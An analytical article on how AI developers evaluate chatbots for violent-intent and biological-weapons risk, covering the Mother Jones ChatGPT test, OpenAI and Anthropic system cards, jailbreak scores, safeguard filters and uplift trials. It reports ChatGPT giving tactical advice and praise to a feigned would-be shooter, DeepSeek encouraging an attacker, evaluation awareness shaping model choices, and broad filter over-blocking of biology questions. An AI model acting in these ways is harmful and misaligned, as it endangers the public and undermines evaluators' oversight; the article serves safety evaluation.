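A single journalist ran the second outside test, so it can't fill that gap. On 14 April 2026, a Mother Jones reporter who has investigated mass shootings for 14 years opened a free ChatGPT account and posed as someone preparing to commit one. The reporter never stated an intention to kill, but mentioned past massacres and made remarks that strongly implied it.

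ChatGPT became cautious on the first attempt and stayed cautious. On the second attempt, it gave tactical advice and a good deal of praise through much of a conversation that lasted about 20 minutes. It refused intermittently at first and consistently only towards the end. An anonymous threat-assessment expert with decades of experience read the whole exchange, called the results "very disturbing" and considered the safeguards sporadic at best.

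The Mother Jones test shows that the failure could happen on an ordinary account, months after OpenAI began promising improvements. Its two attempts give almost no information about how often the failure happens, because one refusal and one failure, treated as random draws, fit any true failure rate from about 1% to 99%. Mother Jones also does not name the model behind the answers, and a spoken conversation may run on a different model from a typed one. The magazine disclosed that its parent organisation is suing OpenAI over copyright. It published long excerpts, so readers can judge the answers.

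OpenAI would not say whether its automated review had flagged the reporter's account. A test that ends with the conversation leaves out this review, the layer of protection that caught the Tumbler Ridge user. The review might have led to a ban an hour later, though that could be too late to stop someone about to act.

### When no single message gives the user away

A refusal evaluation that grades one request at a time works when the request is openly harmful, but it works badly when someone asks about a legal purchase, a past attack and a building's opening hours on different days. Each question is reasonable, and refusing any of them would be over-refusal.

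Some invented numbers show how the picture changes as messages accumulate. Suppose that one user in a million is planning an attack, and that each of three ordinary-looking messages is 50 times as common among such users as among everyone else. If the signals are independent:

- after one message, the chance that the user is planning an attack is about 1 in 20,000;
- after two, it is about 1 in 400;
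- after three, it is about 1 in 9.

Refusing at the first message would turn away about 20,000 innocent people for every attacker, so the model should answer, and a single-request test would correctly pass it. By the third message, there are eight innocent people for every attacker, and withholding practical detail from all of them to hinder the attacker seems justified. The same test would still pass a model that gave that detail, which would be incorrect.

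Reporting all nine to the police is harder to defend, so the threshold for a referral has to be higher than the threshold for a cautious reply. The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI's leaders decided not to contact the authorities about a Texas teenager who had spent hours on ChatGPT imagining an attack on his school. He is not known to have hurt anyone. They made the same decision about the Tumbler Ridge user, who later killed eight people. Only the decision about the Tumbler Ridge user looks wrong in hindsight, but the company had to make both without knowing what either user would do.

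Testing for this kind of risk requires whole conversations, and sometimes several. In Anthropic's 2025 exchange with OpenAI, its simulated users held long conversations but often asked for harmful help outright.

### OpenAI's changes in 2026

OpenAI said in a statement on 28 April 2026 that it trains its models to refuse requests for instructions, tactics and planning that could enable violence, while still allowing neutral questions about violence for educational or preventive purposes. It said automated systems flag suspicious accounts and trained staff review them in context. It also acknowledged that a single message may seem harmless even when it is part of a worrying pattern within a conversation or across several.

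On a point directly relevant to Tumbler Ridge, OpenAI says in the statement that it still refers cases to the police when it sees an imminent and credible risk, but it describes its criteria as flexible because a user may never spell out the target, means and timing of an attack. That assumption is sensible, but flexible criteria are hard for an outsider to check, and OpenAI gave no figures in the statement on how often it had applied them.

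Test results followed two weeks later, in OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026). The company had updated its training so that ChatGPT would give more weight to warning signs from earlier in a conversation. It had also introduced "safety summaries", which work across conversations:

1. A model trained for safety reasoning writes a short factual note when a conversation contains serious warning signs.
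2. The system keeps the note for a limited time.
3. If a later conversation raises a serious safety concern, ChatGPT receives the note and can refuse details, calm the situation or direct the user to help.

OpenAI tested the changes on difficult conversations designed to resemble high-risk situations. In cases of possible harm to others, the rate of safe responses rose by 16% within a single long conversation and by 52% across several conversations with GPT-5.5 Instant, ChatGPT's default model at the time.

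OpenAI did not publish the rates before and after the update, or say whether it meant percentages or percentage points. The 52% gain still limits how high the earlier rate could have been. If the gain is relative, the earlier rate was at most 66%, since 66% × 1.52 is already 100%. If it is in percentage points, the earlier rate was at most 48%. Either way, the model without the update fell short of the intended response in at least a third of these cases. The cases were deliberately hard, so this isn't the failure rate for ordinary users, but it supports the reporter's impression that April's safeguards were patchy. The 16% gain is less informative because it could be a rise from 50% to 58% or from 86% to nearly 100%.

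A summary can also be wrong, and the error could carry over into a user's later conversations. In more than 4,000 evaluations, the summaries averaged 4.93 out of 5 for relevance and 4.34 for factual accuracy, which matters more to someone under suspicion. OpenAI found no meaningful difference in users' preferences between everyday chats with and without the summaries.

The company's regular tests changed more slowly. The August update to OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026) includes simulated users who adapt over a long conversation, but only for mental health, emotional reliance and self-harm. For violence, it relies on a set of difficult examples drawn from real use. The share of acceptable responses on violent wrongdoing rose from 0.913 for the original GPT-5.5 Instant to 0.959 after a May update, and was the same for GPT-5.6 Sol.

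Those standard tests grade only the final response in a conversation, but in the simulated conversations OpenAI counts every reply that breaks its rules. The Mother Jones conversation ended with ChatGPT declining to help, so a grader who looked only at the last reply would have marked it as safe.

OpenAI also began to report on its referrals to the police. It referred more than 200 cases in the third quarter of 2026, and ChatGPT can now end conversations that show a fixation on violence, according to IT之家's *OpenAI：ChatGPT可自动终止表现出暴力执念的对话* (2026). To judge whether OpenAI's threshold for referral is right, readers would also need to know how many of these cases proved serious and how many serious cases it did not refer.

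### Violent intent in the GPT-6 Astra card

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 with tests for risks that single-request tests miss. The tests use conversations about self-harm and violence in which typically no single message reveals what the user intends, though the whole conversation may make it clear. The model has to notice the signs and try to calm the situation. OpenAI tested the model alone and then with "safety context", the safeguard that combines signals from separate conversations. OpenAI reports significant gains for Astra on every test set.

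Testing the model both with and without a record of the user's past is good practice because it separates what the model can infer on its own from what depends on that record. The record will be missing for anyone who opens a new account that OpenAI doesn't connect to the old one.

Other tests cover agents, and OpenAI grades an agent's actions as well as its final response. A refusal at the end does little good if the agent has already done the research or placed an order. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) states that Astra handles harmful requests of this kind more safely than GPT-5.6 Sol, and gives help with planning a violent attack as an example.

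The card also includes scores for how well each model resists jailbreaks about violence. OpenAI used automated attackers to write a fixed set of prompts, then measured how often each model withheld unsafe help. It switched off the production filters for this test.

| Model | Violence, moderate | Violence, severe |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 Thinking | 22.3% | 38.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 21.6% | 48.3% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 94.7% | 98.3% |
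| GPT-6 Sol | 89.5% | 90.5% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 77.0% | 89.3% |

The rise is so large partly because the attackers designed the prompts to defeat earlier GPT models, which were therefore bound to do badly. Astra's result is more informative than the size of the gap. Half the prompts came from an attacker that OpenAI had not used to generate training data, which makes it less likely that Astra had merely learned to recognise one attacker's style. OpenAI acknowledges that some of Luna's improvement may come from refusing more requests of every kind.

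None of these percentages measures how well a model detects hidden intent. A jailbreak disguises a request that is harmful in itself, but a person preparing an attack may be able to ask questions that look harmless without any disguise. A model could score 98.3% on jailbreaks and still do poorly at detecting that person's intent.

### If the facts are public anyway

A sceptic could accept all of this and still doubt that it matters. Facts about guns, buildings and past attacks are available in libraries, shops and search results, and a lack of information has seldom stopped would-be attackers. The chatbots in these conversations might provide almost no uplift over a search engine, in which case stricter refusals would mainly inconvenience hunters, novelists and students.

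This is largely right as a claim about information, and the CCDH and Mother Jones tests don't contradict it, because neither compared a chatbot with a search engine. But unlike a search engine, which returns the same page to everyone, a chatbot can fit scattered facts to one person's situation and revise the result when that person raises a problem, all within minutes.

Chatbots can also encourage users, which is probably the more important difference. Threat assessment specialists told Mother Jones that chatbots make it far easier than ordinary internet use does for a troubled person to move from violent thoughts towards action. They described cases in which a chatbot's flattery and tactical advice fed a user's delusions and sped up the planning before someone intervened. DeepSeek, for example, wished a would-be attacker a "Happy (and safe) shooting!", according to CCDH's summary of its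 report, which beSpacific's *Killer Apps* reproduces.

This evidence consists of specialists' accounts of selected cases, with no comparison group. The people in those cases might have become dangerous without a chatbot, and testing this experimentally would be unethical. The specialists' claim is still plausible. The objection that the facts are already public doesn't refute it, because a person who knows how to carry out an attack may still be undecided about whether to do it.

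The expert who reviewed the reporter's conversation said that young attackers in particular are often deeply ambivalent, and that the right response is to ask what is wrong and urge them to tell someone. ChatGPT did essentially none of this in its replies. A flat refusal would also fall short of that standard, though a refusal test would count it as a success. CCDH's measure of discouragement and OpenAI's newer tests, which require the model to calm the situation, are closer to what the expert described.

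Digital Public Square, a Canadian nonprofit, is building a benchmark that could bring specialists' judgement into the scoring from the start. Its partner is the Christchurch Call Foundation, which works against terrorist and violent extremist content online. Windeler and Rice write in *Can AI Chatbots Safely Navigate Conversations Involving Radicalization to Violence?* that few earlier tests follow long conversations or examine how a person gradually comes to accept violence, and that more could draw on a broad range of experts.

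Their method has three stages. First, researchers use open-source intelligence to write opening messages like those a vulnerable person might send. A panel, including practitioners who work directly with people leaving violent extremism, checks that the messages are realistic. Next, an AI system plays the user in a full conversation with the chatbot. Finally, human and AI judges score the conversation using a rubric that experts helped to write, and the AI judges are checked against the experts' scores.

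Windeler and Rice planned to publish results later in 2026 and have invited other researchers to use the dataset and tools. Those researchers could run the same scenarios on each new model, giving outsiders a before-and-after comparison that the CCDH and Mother Jones tests together cannot provide. The comparison would not directly test the companies' replies to CCDH, however, because the dataset's conversations are more about glorifying and justifying violence than about choosing a target or a weapon.

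## Claude Mythos and Claude Fable after the first threshold was crossed

Anthropic's policy sets two capability thresholds for chemical and biological weapons and none for attacks with guns and explosives. In 2025 the company added safeguards to Claude Opus 4 because it could not rule out that the model had crossed the lower threshold, which concerns known weapons. By mid-2026 it was treating its strongest models as past that threshold, and its testers were trying to work out how close the models were to the upper one, which concerns new weapons.

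### A new policy and a reworded threshold

Until February 2026, Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy required a yes-or-no decision about whether each model needed the protections of a particular AI Safety Level. Testers looked for results that could settle this, such as a score lower than a dangerous model would get. But in its system card for Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic repeated an earlier warning that confidently ruling out its higher thresholds was "becoming increasingly difficult", partly because the model was reaching scores it was supposed to fall below if it wasn't dangerous.

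The policy Anthropic adopted that month still requires the company to say whether a model has crossed each threshold, and also to judge the overall risk once its safeguards are in place. Anthropic publishes that judgement in regular Risk Reports, which cover all its models together, whereas a system card covers one new model. If the new model is significantly more capable than its predecessors, Anthropic must explain how it changes the existing risk analysis.

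It makes sense to judge ability and safeguards together, since a strong model behind good filters may be less dangerous than a weaker one without them. But an overall judgement is harder to prove wrong. If a developer names a cut-off in advance, others can tell when it ignores that cut-off, whereas almost any score can be consistent with a broad assessment. Anthropic conceded in its April 2026 card for Claude Mythos Preview that its conclusions increasingly depended on subjective judgement. The policy also lets the company say less about whether a model has crossed a threshold when the matching safeguards are already in place.

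CB-1, the lower threshold, covers models that can significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds make known weapons. CB-2, the upper threshold, covers new weapons, and Anthropic has changed its wording but kept the name. In April, it covered any model that could "significantly help" threat actors, such as moderately resourced teams with expert support, cause damage far beyond that of COVID-19. Anthropic noted that many models already met this definition if it was read literally, because they made such teams more productive in general, and said it would probably revise the text. By June, the test was whether a well-resourced team could use the model to do what would otherwise require recruiting one of a few world-leading specialists. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, lists the updated threshold among the changes to the policy.

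The rewording affected the result for Claude Mythos 5. In the model's June card, Anthropic (2026) concluded that it could probably speed up well-resourced expert teams working on new biological weapons and materially improve their chances. That sounds very much like significant help, so Mythos 5 would arguably have crossed CB-2 under the April definition. The newer definition is clearer, and Anthropic had pointed out the flaw in the old one before publishing the Mythos 5 results. Still, "CB-2 not crossed" means something different in the April and June cards.

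### The trials of Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic did not release Claude Mythos Preview to the public. For the slow tests that involve people, Anthropic used a helpful-only version from an earlier stage of training, which it believed had similar abilities to the final model.

The expert red-teamers gave the model a median uplift rating of 2 out of 4, which just reached the level Anthropic had set as a sign of CB-1 ability. Two biology experts gave it a 3, meaning it was as useful as a knowledgeable specialist. The experts also rated the feasibility of the plans they developed with the model, on a scale from 0 to 3. Anthropic reported that most of them produced a plan they thought had only narrow gaps, though closing those gaps took considerable outside expertise. The experts valued the model's ability to compress weeks of reading across several fields into one session. Their most common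 complaint was that it tended to propose complicated designs over simple ones that were more likely to work.

In the virology protocol trial, biologists with PhDs but no weapons experience had 16 hours to write a complete laboratory protocol for a difficult virus already described in published work. The control group of six had only the internet, ten had Claude Opus 4.6 and 12 had Mythos Preview. Mythos Preview also did the task five times by itself. Graders used a 96-point rubric with 18 critical points, where any error would make the whole procedure fail.

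| Group | Average critical failures, out of 18 |
|---|---|
| People with Claude Opus 4.5 (an earlier trial) | 5.6 |
| People with Claude Opus 4.6 | 6.6 |
| People with Claude Mythos Preview | 4.3 |
| Claude Mythos Preview alone | 4.0 |

Nobody produced a complete protocol. The best protocols written with Mythos Preview and with Opus 4.6 each had two critical failures. People with Mythos Preview did significantly better than the control group, which averaged 0.27 of the available points according to *Section 2*, an online summary of that part of the card. The model working alone averaged 0.68. The people who used it seem to have added little, as in the computer-based trial by Zhang and colleagues.

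Anthropic had decided that an average below 1.8 critical failures would be notable. If all 18 points were equally hard and errors were independent, the chance of a protocol with no critical failures would be about 0.03% at an average of 6.6 failures, 0.7% at 4.3, and 15% at 1.8. Real errors cluster around the hardest steps, so these figures are rough, but they suggest that a model can improve a great deal before anyone using it writes a protocol with no critical failures. The average number of failures is therefore a better early warning than the number of complete protocols, which was zero for every model, but it is noisy. Opus 4.6 did worse than the older Opus 4.5, perhaps because the groups were small or because the Opus 4.5 group could spread its 16 hours over four days instead of three.

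In the third exercise, the catastrophic scenario trial, ten more biologists with PhDs used Mythos Preview for up to 16 hours to plan a biological catastrophe. There was no control group. External experts judged how much the model had contributed and whether each plan could work. Anthropic would have considered even one plan notable if it did well on both counts and the results stood out from those of earlier models. The experts found no such plan and saw no clear change from earlier models. They noticed that the model sometimes elaborated on a participant's unworkable idea without questioning it.

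Anthropic contrasted these ten biologists with its expert red-teamers, who could consistently build largely feasible scenarios, and concluded that the model multiplies existing skill. That is plausible, but the scoring exaggerates the contrast because the experts rated their own plans, while outsiders rated the biologists' plans.

### What the later cards kept and dropped

In June 2026 Anthropic released a stronger model in two forms, Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5, which differ only in their safeguards. It updated both in September and November. The weapons tests mostly used Mythos or a helpful-only version.

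| Test | Mythos Preview (April) | Mythos 5 (June) | Mythos 5.1 (September) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert red-teaming | Median uplift 2 of 4 | Strongest model the experts had evaluated | Median of 2 in biology |
| Virology protocol trial | 4.3 critical failures | Dropped | Not used |
| Catastrophic scenario trial | Ten individuals, no plan both workable and highly uplifted | Five teams of three, critical gaps in every plan | Dropped |
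| Defensive tabletop exercise | Not used | Two generalist teams beat all the specialists | Specialists slightly ahead |
| Long virology tasks (0.80 is notable) | 0.81 and 0.94 | 0.77 and 0.91 | 0.81 and 0.87 |
| Virology Capabilities Test (experts: 0.22) | 0.57 | 0.56 | 0.58 on an updated version |
| DNA screening test | Not reliable | Succeeded for 2 of 10 targets | Succeeded for 1 of 10 targets, to be retired |

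Only the automated tests were run in much the same form each time, but the models scored too high for these tests to measure much more. All three models scored more than twice the expert average on the Virology Capabilities Test. Mythos 5 fell below the 0.80 cut-off on one virology task, but Anthropic found that its answers were shorter and skipped small steps that earned points under the rubric. Relying on the cut-off alone would therefore have understated the model's ability.

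In June, a model would have caused high concern on the DNA screening test if it got past every screening method for one pathogen. In September, it had to meet all the criteria for all ten pathogens on every method to cause the same concern. That standard is far harder to meet, and Anthropic did not explain the change. Anthropic plans to drop the test because it doubts that a passing design would work in a laboratory.

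Anthropic made bigger changes to the human trials. For Mythos 5, it gave the scenario task to teams of a biologist, someone with operational experience and a skilled user of language models, which is closer to how a serious group might work. It also ran a chemistry trial in which seven chemists with PhDs used the model and three had only the internet. The chemists with the model did better, and the overall uplift was moderate. Anthropic listed neither trial among its tests for Mythos 5.1. Some of Anthropic's own science fellows joined the red-teaming for the first time for that model, and graders found their plans only marginally feasible.

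With both trials gone, the September card had no comparison between people with the model and people without it. Its evidence about uplift came from ratings and the tabletop exercise.

### A defensive exercise close to the border

The tabletop exercise used a beneficial task as a stand-in for a dangerous one. Each team paired a biologist with an expert in using language models and had 16 hours to design a way to protect rice from a hypothetical engineered fungus. Three of the six biologists in June specialized in plant disease. If the other three did as well as the specialists, the model might be replacing rare expertise, which is the concern behind CB-2.

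Two of the three generalist teams beat every specialist team on both scientific quality and feasibility. Graders estimated that the work would have taken 40 to 95 working days without AI. Anthropic called this the strongest sign of CB-2 ability from any single test.

Six teams are too few to establish much. If all six had been equally good and their order had been random, generalists would have taken the top two places one time in five. No one did the task without the model, so it isn't clear how far ahead the specialists would normally have been. When Anthropic repeated the exercise with Mythos 5.1, two specialist teams slightly outscored three generalist teams, although graders could not reliably tell the two kinds of submission apart. This reversal was probably noise, because the newer model was somewhat more capable overall.

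Anthropic concluded in June that Mythos 5 was "near the border" of CB-2 but had not crossed it, mainly because the model rarely produced ideas that reviewers considered new and had poor strategic judgement, sometimes carrying out a plan after noticing a flaw in it. Anthropic could not test whether the model's biological designs would work. It rated the catastrophic risk from new weapons as low, but higher than for any earlier model.

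The weaknesses remained in September, and Anthropic identified two more. Mythos 5.1 sometimes misreported the findings of published studies, and it made laboratory plans that ignored limits such as the available space and staff. Anthropic suspected that these failings were worse in the helpful-only version its red-teamers had used. The argument that the model has not reached CB-2 depends on its weaknesses, so if the tested version was less capable than the one vetted customers receive, the tests understated the risk. Anthropic acknowledged that this possibility modestly reduced its confidence.

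### The outside review of the Mythos 5.1 decision

Independent reviewers of the published evidence agreed that Mythos 5.1 probably falls short of CB-2, but they were less satisfied with how Anthropic reached that conclusion.

They thought it depended too heavily on a small number of expert opinions, possibly fewer than ten. Of the three people who rated the model's help with chemical weapons, two rated it as comparable to a knowledgeable specialist and the third gave it 0. With so few raters, one more or one fewer sceptic changes the overall result. Anthropic's April rule required the top rating from at least three experts, so if it had been applied to chemistry alone, all three raters would have had to give the top rating.

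The reviewers also suspected that one automated test had underestimated the model. In that test, people and models study a small set of RNA sequences, predict how well others will perform and design better ones. People had up to three hours, while the model had two hours of computing and a million tokens (the units of text it reads and writes), which cost about $50. The reviewers estimated that people had two to ten times the resources. Cost is a poor guide to whether a model has had a fair chance. The reviewers' other suggestion, to publish how the score changes as the budget grows, is better.

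The September card describes a longer version of the test, in which models had 24 hours, two million tokens and eight graded reports from earlier attempts. Mythos 5.1 improved on every measure, which supports the reviewers' suspicion that the standard version does not show all the model can do. Because Anthropic added the time, tokens and reports together, readers can't tell which of them helped.

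The reviewers were most concerned about the lack of an outside check. METR had tested the model's ability to automate AI research, but Anthropic disclosed no equivalent assessment for chemical and biological risk. An outside firm, Frontier Design Group, ran the tabletop exercise and independent experts graded it, but this didn't provide an outside opinion on whether the evidence justified the decision. The reviewers wanted someone to see all the unpublished data, ask follow-up questions and publish a conclusion, as the biosecurity organisation SecureBio had done for one of Anthropic's Risk Reports. They also asked for more experts and new automated tests. These requests are reasonable because Anthropic itself described the decision as uncertain, and the assessor could keep dangerous details private.

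Anthropic tested more people for its next card, which partly addressed one of the requests. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes results from two planning scenarios with 16 participants each, one about viruses that infect bacteria and the other about rare-earth metals. Most participants said they could not have finished in 16 hours without the model. Graders estimated that the work would have taken 15 working days without it, compared with 8.4 for submissions made with Claude Opus 5.5. But no report scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. The tasks had changed since June, so the 15 days can't be compared with the earlier estimate of 40 to 95.

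Mowshowitz agreed that Mythos 5.2 had not crossed CB-2, but asked what result would have shown that it had, and doubted that this kind of testing would reveal the crossing in advance. That doubt is justified because Anthropic published no criteria for what would count as a notable result in the tabletop exercise it described in June and September, so even a striking result could only be one consideration among several. In April, it had stated beforehand which ratings and plans it would consider notable.

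### One model with two sets of safeguards

Anthropic was uncertain enough about CB-2 to add safeguards without declaring the threshold crossed. Mythos 5 went to a small number of trusted partners, at first organisations that defend important software. Fable 5 went to everyone, with extra filters for biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. The biology filter works as follows:

1. A smaller AI system, called a classifier, checks whether a user is asking for restricted biology or the model is producing it.
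2. If the classifier detects restricted material in one of Anthropic's own apps, the system passes the request to the latest Claude Opus model and tells the user.
3. If the request comes through the programming interface, the system blocks it by default and gives a reason. Developers can choose to have the Opus model answer instead.

Separate filters for clearly harmful requests, which Anthropic already used on its other recent frontier models, remain in place.

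Handing a request to a weaker model is less restrictive than refusing it, because the user still gets an answer. The protection depends on how capable the weaker model is. At launch, the weaker model was Claude Opus 4.8, which Anthropic had found did not advance the frontier. Opus 4.8 still scored 0.47 on the Virology Capabilities Test, about twice the expert average, so the hand-over does little to withhold that kind of knowledge. It is better suited to the CB-2 concern, where the difference between the strongest model and the next one matters more.

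The filter blocked far more than dangerous research. Anthropic said it had deliberately launched Fable 5 with almost all biology queries blocked, and that waiting for a more precise filter would have delayed the release by weeks or months. Pharmaphorum's *Anthropic puts life sciences at heart of new AI model* reports a backlash from AI researchers over the rerouting of questions in biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. Mowshowitz's *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* calls the range of affected biology questions "sometimes comically" broad.

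An ordinary over-refusal score would show little of this. According to the June card, the model very rarely refused harmless requests on the sensitive subjects Anthropic tested. The trouble came from a system-level safeguard, which a test of the model alone leaves out. A biologist deciding whether Fable 5 was usable needed to know how often the filter intervened.

On 7 August Anthropic reported that an update had cut the number of biology requests Fable 5 handed to a weaker model by about 85% in its own testing. Its staff had rewritten the classifier's rules with expert advice, used the new rules to produce training examples, and retrained the classifier. Requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design still go to the weaker model, which was by then Claude Opus 5, so Anthropic accepts that Fable 5 is not yet usable for professional biology or drug development.

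The 85% is a relative reduction, and Anthropic did not give the rate before or after the update. If the filter had interrupted 200 of every 1,000 biology conversations, it would now interrupt 30. Unless the new filter misses requests it should catch, at least 85% of the hand-overs at launch must have involved requests that Anthropic no longer thinks it needs to stop. Anthropic said it had verified that the classifier still generally responds to harmful and dual-use research, but it published no miss rate, so readers cannot tell whether the update weakened protection.

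Professional scientists can apply for looser safeguards through the Life Sciences Verification Program, which Anthropic had recently expanded when it launched the 5.2 models in November (*Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026). Protection therefore depends partly on vetting people, and neither vetting nor filters help if someone steals the model. In June, Anthropic wrote that a determined and well-resourced state could have a significant chance of gaining access to Mythos 5's biological abilities without the safeguards, for example through theft, but that it did not think such states were making this a priority.

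### Scientists who drew Anthropic's attention

On 10 September 2026, nine days after the date on the Mythos 5.1 card, Anthropic disclosed five worrying cases from real use. It said it had blocked scientists who used Claude "in ways that could support biological weapons development", according to CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI for possible biological weapons* (2026).

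"Could support" is a much weaker claim than a finding that anyone intended to build a weapon. Vaccine researchers grow the pathogens they want to protect people from, so a conversation about that work may look the same whether its purpose is a vaccine or a weapon. Anthropic had made this point in August, warning that sophisticated actors know how to disguise dangerous tasks as ordinary research.

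Even so, the cases provide evidence that is unavailable from tests before release. Anthropic hired or invited the people in its trials, told them what to attempt and often gave them a model without refusal training. Such a trial can estimate what would happen if somebody tried, but not whether anyone will. Monitoring shows who is asking, how they phrase their requests and whether they return after a refusal. It can also follow a project over several weeks, whereas a trial participant has 16 hours. Mowshowitz notes that Fable customers must let Anthropic keep their data for 30 days. This gives its staff time to review conversations that seemed harmless at first.

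Real use also avoids the problem that a model may act differently when it recognises an artificial test. In Anthropic's general audits of Mythos 5.2's behaviour, 43% of transcripts showed internal signs that evaluation awareness had shaped one of the model's choices (cheema, 2026, *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*).

CB-1 concerns people with basic technical backgrounds, but the people Anthropic blocked were scientists, who have laboratory skills that beginners lack. In the June chemistry tests, the model was more useful to people with more expertise. If that pattern holds in biology, trained people who misuse a model may be more dangerous than novices, and a scientific qualification is not enough to justify giving someone access to Mythos.

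Five cases are weak evidence of how common such use is, because Anthropic has no direct way to count the people its monitoring missed. If the monitoring finds half of the people who use Claude this way, there were about ten, and if it finds one in 20, there were about 100. The cases also don't measure uplift, because nobody knows how far the same scientists would have got without Claude.

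## GPT-6 Astra and the use of question sets in place of human trials

OpenAI published its card for GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026. It relied mostly on substitutes for human trials, as Anthropic did for Claude Mythos 5.1, whose card is dated two days earlier. OpenAI used written questions about laboratory work to decide whether Astra had reached OpenAI's High level in biology, and prediction exercises to decide whether it had reached Critical. OpenAI also drew on red-teaming, outside testing and earlier laboratory studies. It concluded that Astra should have the High safeguards but had not reached Critical.

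Human trials are too slow to repeat for every model, and OpenAI replaced Astra as its flagship after 11 weeks. A question set gives a result in time for the release, but it measures only how well the model answers the questions. OpenAI still has to argue what that result implies about what a person could do with the model's help.

### From a definition to a test

OpenAI's two levels, High and Critical, match the split in its *Preparing for future AI capabilities in biology* between people with minimal expertise and highly skilled people. The High level covers novices and known threats, while the Critical level covers experts and new threats, or a model that completes the whole engineering cycle alone.

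No exam measures either of these directly, so OpenAI starts from a hypothesis about what holds people back. It supposes that the obstacle for novices is practical laboratory skill, so the High tests cover laboratory troubleshooting. For experts, it lists several obstacles, including coming up with ideas and designing new pathogens, so the Critical tests cover biological design. If the hypothesis is wrong, a model could score badly and still remove the real obstacle, or score well and make little difference.

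### Four sets of questions about laboratory work

OpenAI used four question sets for the High level:

- **ProtocolQA Open-Ended** has 108 questions. Each takes a commonly published laboratory procedure, introduces a serious error, describes the failed result and asks for a correction.
- **TroubleshootingBench** has 156 questions of a similar kind. Scientists wrote them from procedures they had used themselves, and the procedures are not available online.
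- **The Virology Capabilities Test** has 322 questions, some with images, and gives no credit for partly correct answers.
- **The tacit-knowledge set** has 60 multiple-choice questions, which OpenAI wrote with the consultancy Gryphon Scientific and has never published. They cover things that people usually learn from colleagues or from their own failed experiments.

OpenAI based the indicative thresholds on human experts' scores. For the first three sets it used the 80th percentile, the score that only about one expert in five beats. It gave ProtocolQA to 19 scientists with PhDs and TroubleshootingBench to 12. For virology it used SecureBio's results from 36 specialists.

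For the tacit-knowledge threshold, OpenAI instead treated the most common expert answer to each question as the group's answer, which gave a baseline of 80%. This makes the threshold harder to reach, because a group's score is often higher than its members' individual scores. If three people are each right 70% of the time and make their mistakes independently, at least two of them will be right about 78% of the time.

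The table shows Astra's scores with the questions it declined to answer counted as wrong, counted as right, and left out. OpenAI published the first two sets of scores, and the third can be calculated from them.

| Question set | Threshold | Refusals counted as wrong | Refusals left out | Refusals counted as right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProtocolQA Open-Ended | 54% | 41.36% | 43% | 45.37% |
| TroubleshootingBench | 36.4% | 48.44% | 57% | 63.46% |
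| Virology Capabilities Test | 31% | 55.78% | 60% | 63.11% |
| Tacit knowledge | 80% | 63.33% | 86% | 90.00% |

OpenAI concluded that Astra was above the threshold on three of the four sets. It was below the threshold on ProtocolQA however refusals are scored, and above it on TroubleshootingBench and the virology set. On the tacit-knowledge set, whether it was above the threshold depends on how refusals are scored.

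### Sixteen refusals

A score of 63.33% on 60 questions means that Astra got 38 right. Counting refusals as right raises the total to 54, so there were 16 refusals, a figure that includes cautious replies that did not fully answer the question. The other six answers were wrong. The three scores are:

- refusals counted as wrong: 38 ÷ 60 = 63%
- refusals counted as right: (38 + 16) ÷ 60 = 90%
- refusals left out: 38 ÷ (60 − 16) = 86%

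The 63% is the share of the exam that a person could get Astra to answer correctly by simply asking. The 90% is an upper limit on what the model knows, because every refusal is counted as a correct answer. The 86% is Astra's accuracy on the questions it answers, and SecureBio also leaves refusals out when it scores its own tests. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) cautions that such scores describe the questions a model answered, not the help available to users once all the safeguards are on.

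The 63% figure is clearly the wrong one for a decision about ability. The choice between the other two matters less. Astra needed 48 correct answers to reach the 80% threshold, so it would have had to answer ten of the 16 refused questions correctly. At the accuracy it showed on the questions it answered, it would have got about 14 right. It might do worse on the refused questions, since the most sensitive ones may also be the most specialised, but it would have to do much worse to miss the threshold. Still, with only 44 answered questions, the margin of error is about ten percentage points either way, so even 86% is not clearly above 80%.

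Both corrections can produce very misleading scores. A model that refused all 60 questions would score 100% under OpenAI's rule, as would a model under SecureBio's rule that answered ten easy questions correctly and refused the rest. OpenAI's rule always gives a score at least as high as SecureBio's, but that score rises when training makes a model more reluctant to answer. On TroubleshootingBench, the two corrected scores differ by more than six points.

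This makes it hard to compare generations of models. OpenAI reported that Astra refused notably more often than earlier models on some of these sets, and attributed the very large jumps in some scores mostly to safety training rather than greater ability. Giving the 60 questions to a helpful-only version, as OpenAI did with the Critical tests, would avoid the problem.

### Predicting harmless experiments

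To test the Critical level directly, evaluators would have a model design a new pathogen and then check whether the design worked. Nobody should run that experiment, so OpenAI uses harmless proxy tasks that it believes require similar skills. In each task, the model receives some of the results from a real biology experiment and predicts the rest. It can write and run code, and for one task it can also use specialised biology models.

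Scientists had already done the experiments, so OpenAI could check the model's predictions against measurements without anyone making something dangerous. For the three newest tests, OpenAI used unpublished data, which a model cannot have memorised.

| Test | What the model predicts | Preliminary threshold | Astra's best score |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAV capsid packaging | How well altered versions of a virus's outer shell package their contents | 0.600 | 0.528 |
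| SHP2 protein function | How small changes affect a well-studied human protein | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| Coronavirus–ACE2 cell entry | How well different viral and animal proteins interact | 0.75 | 0.45 |
| Phage–plasmid co-evolution | Which mutations will appear next in viruses that infect bacteria and in their surroundings | 9.40 (lower is better) | 12.58 |

Astra came closest to the threshold on the packaging test, which measures how well the predicted ranking matches the real one. A perfect match scores 1. A simple method using a freely available protein model scores 0.288, and Astra covered about three-quarters of the distance from that score to the threshold. On the SHP2 test, its predictions accounted for 40% of the variation in the results, and the threshold was 60%.

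The gap on the evolution test is larger than it looks because the score is logarithmic. If OpenAI uses natural logarithms and averages over mutations, as is usual, a score of 12.58 means the model gave the mutations that actually occurred about one twenty-fourth of the probability needed to reach the threshold.

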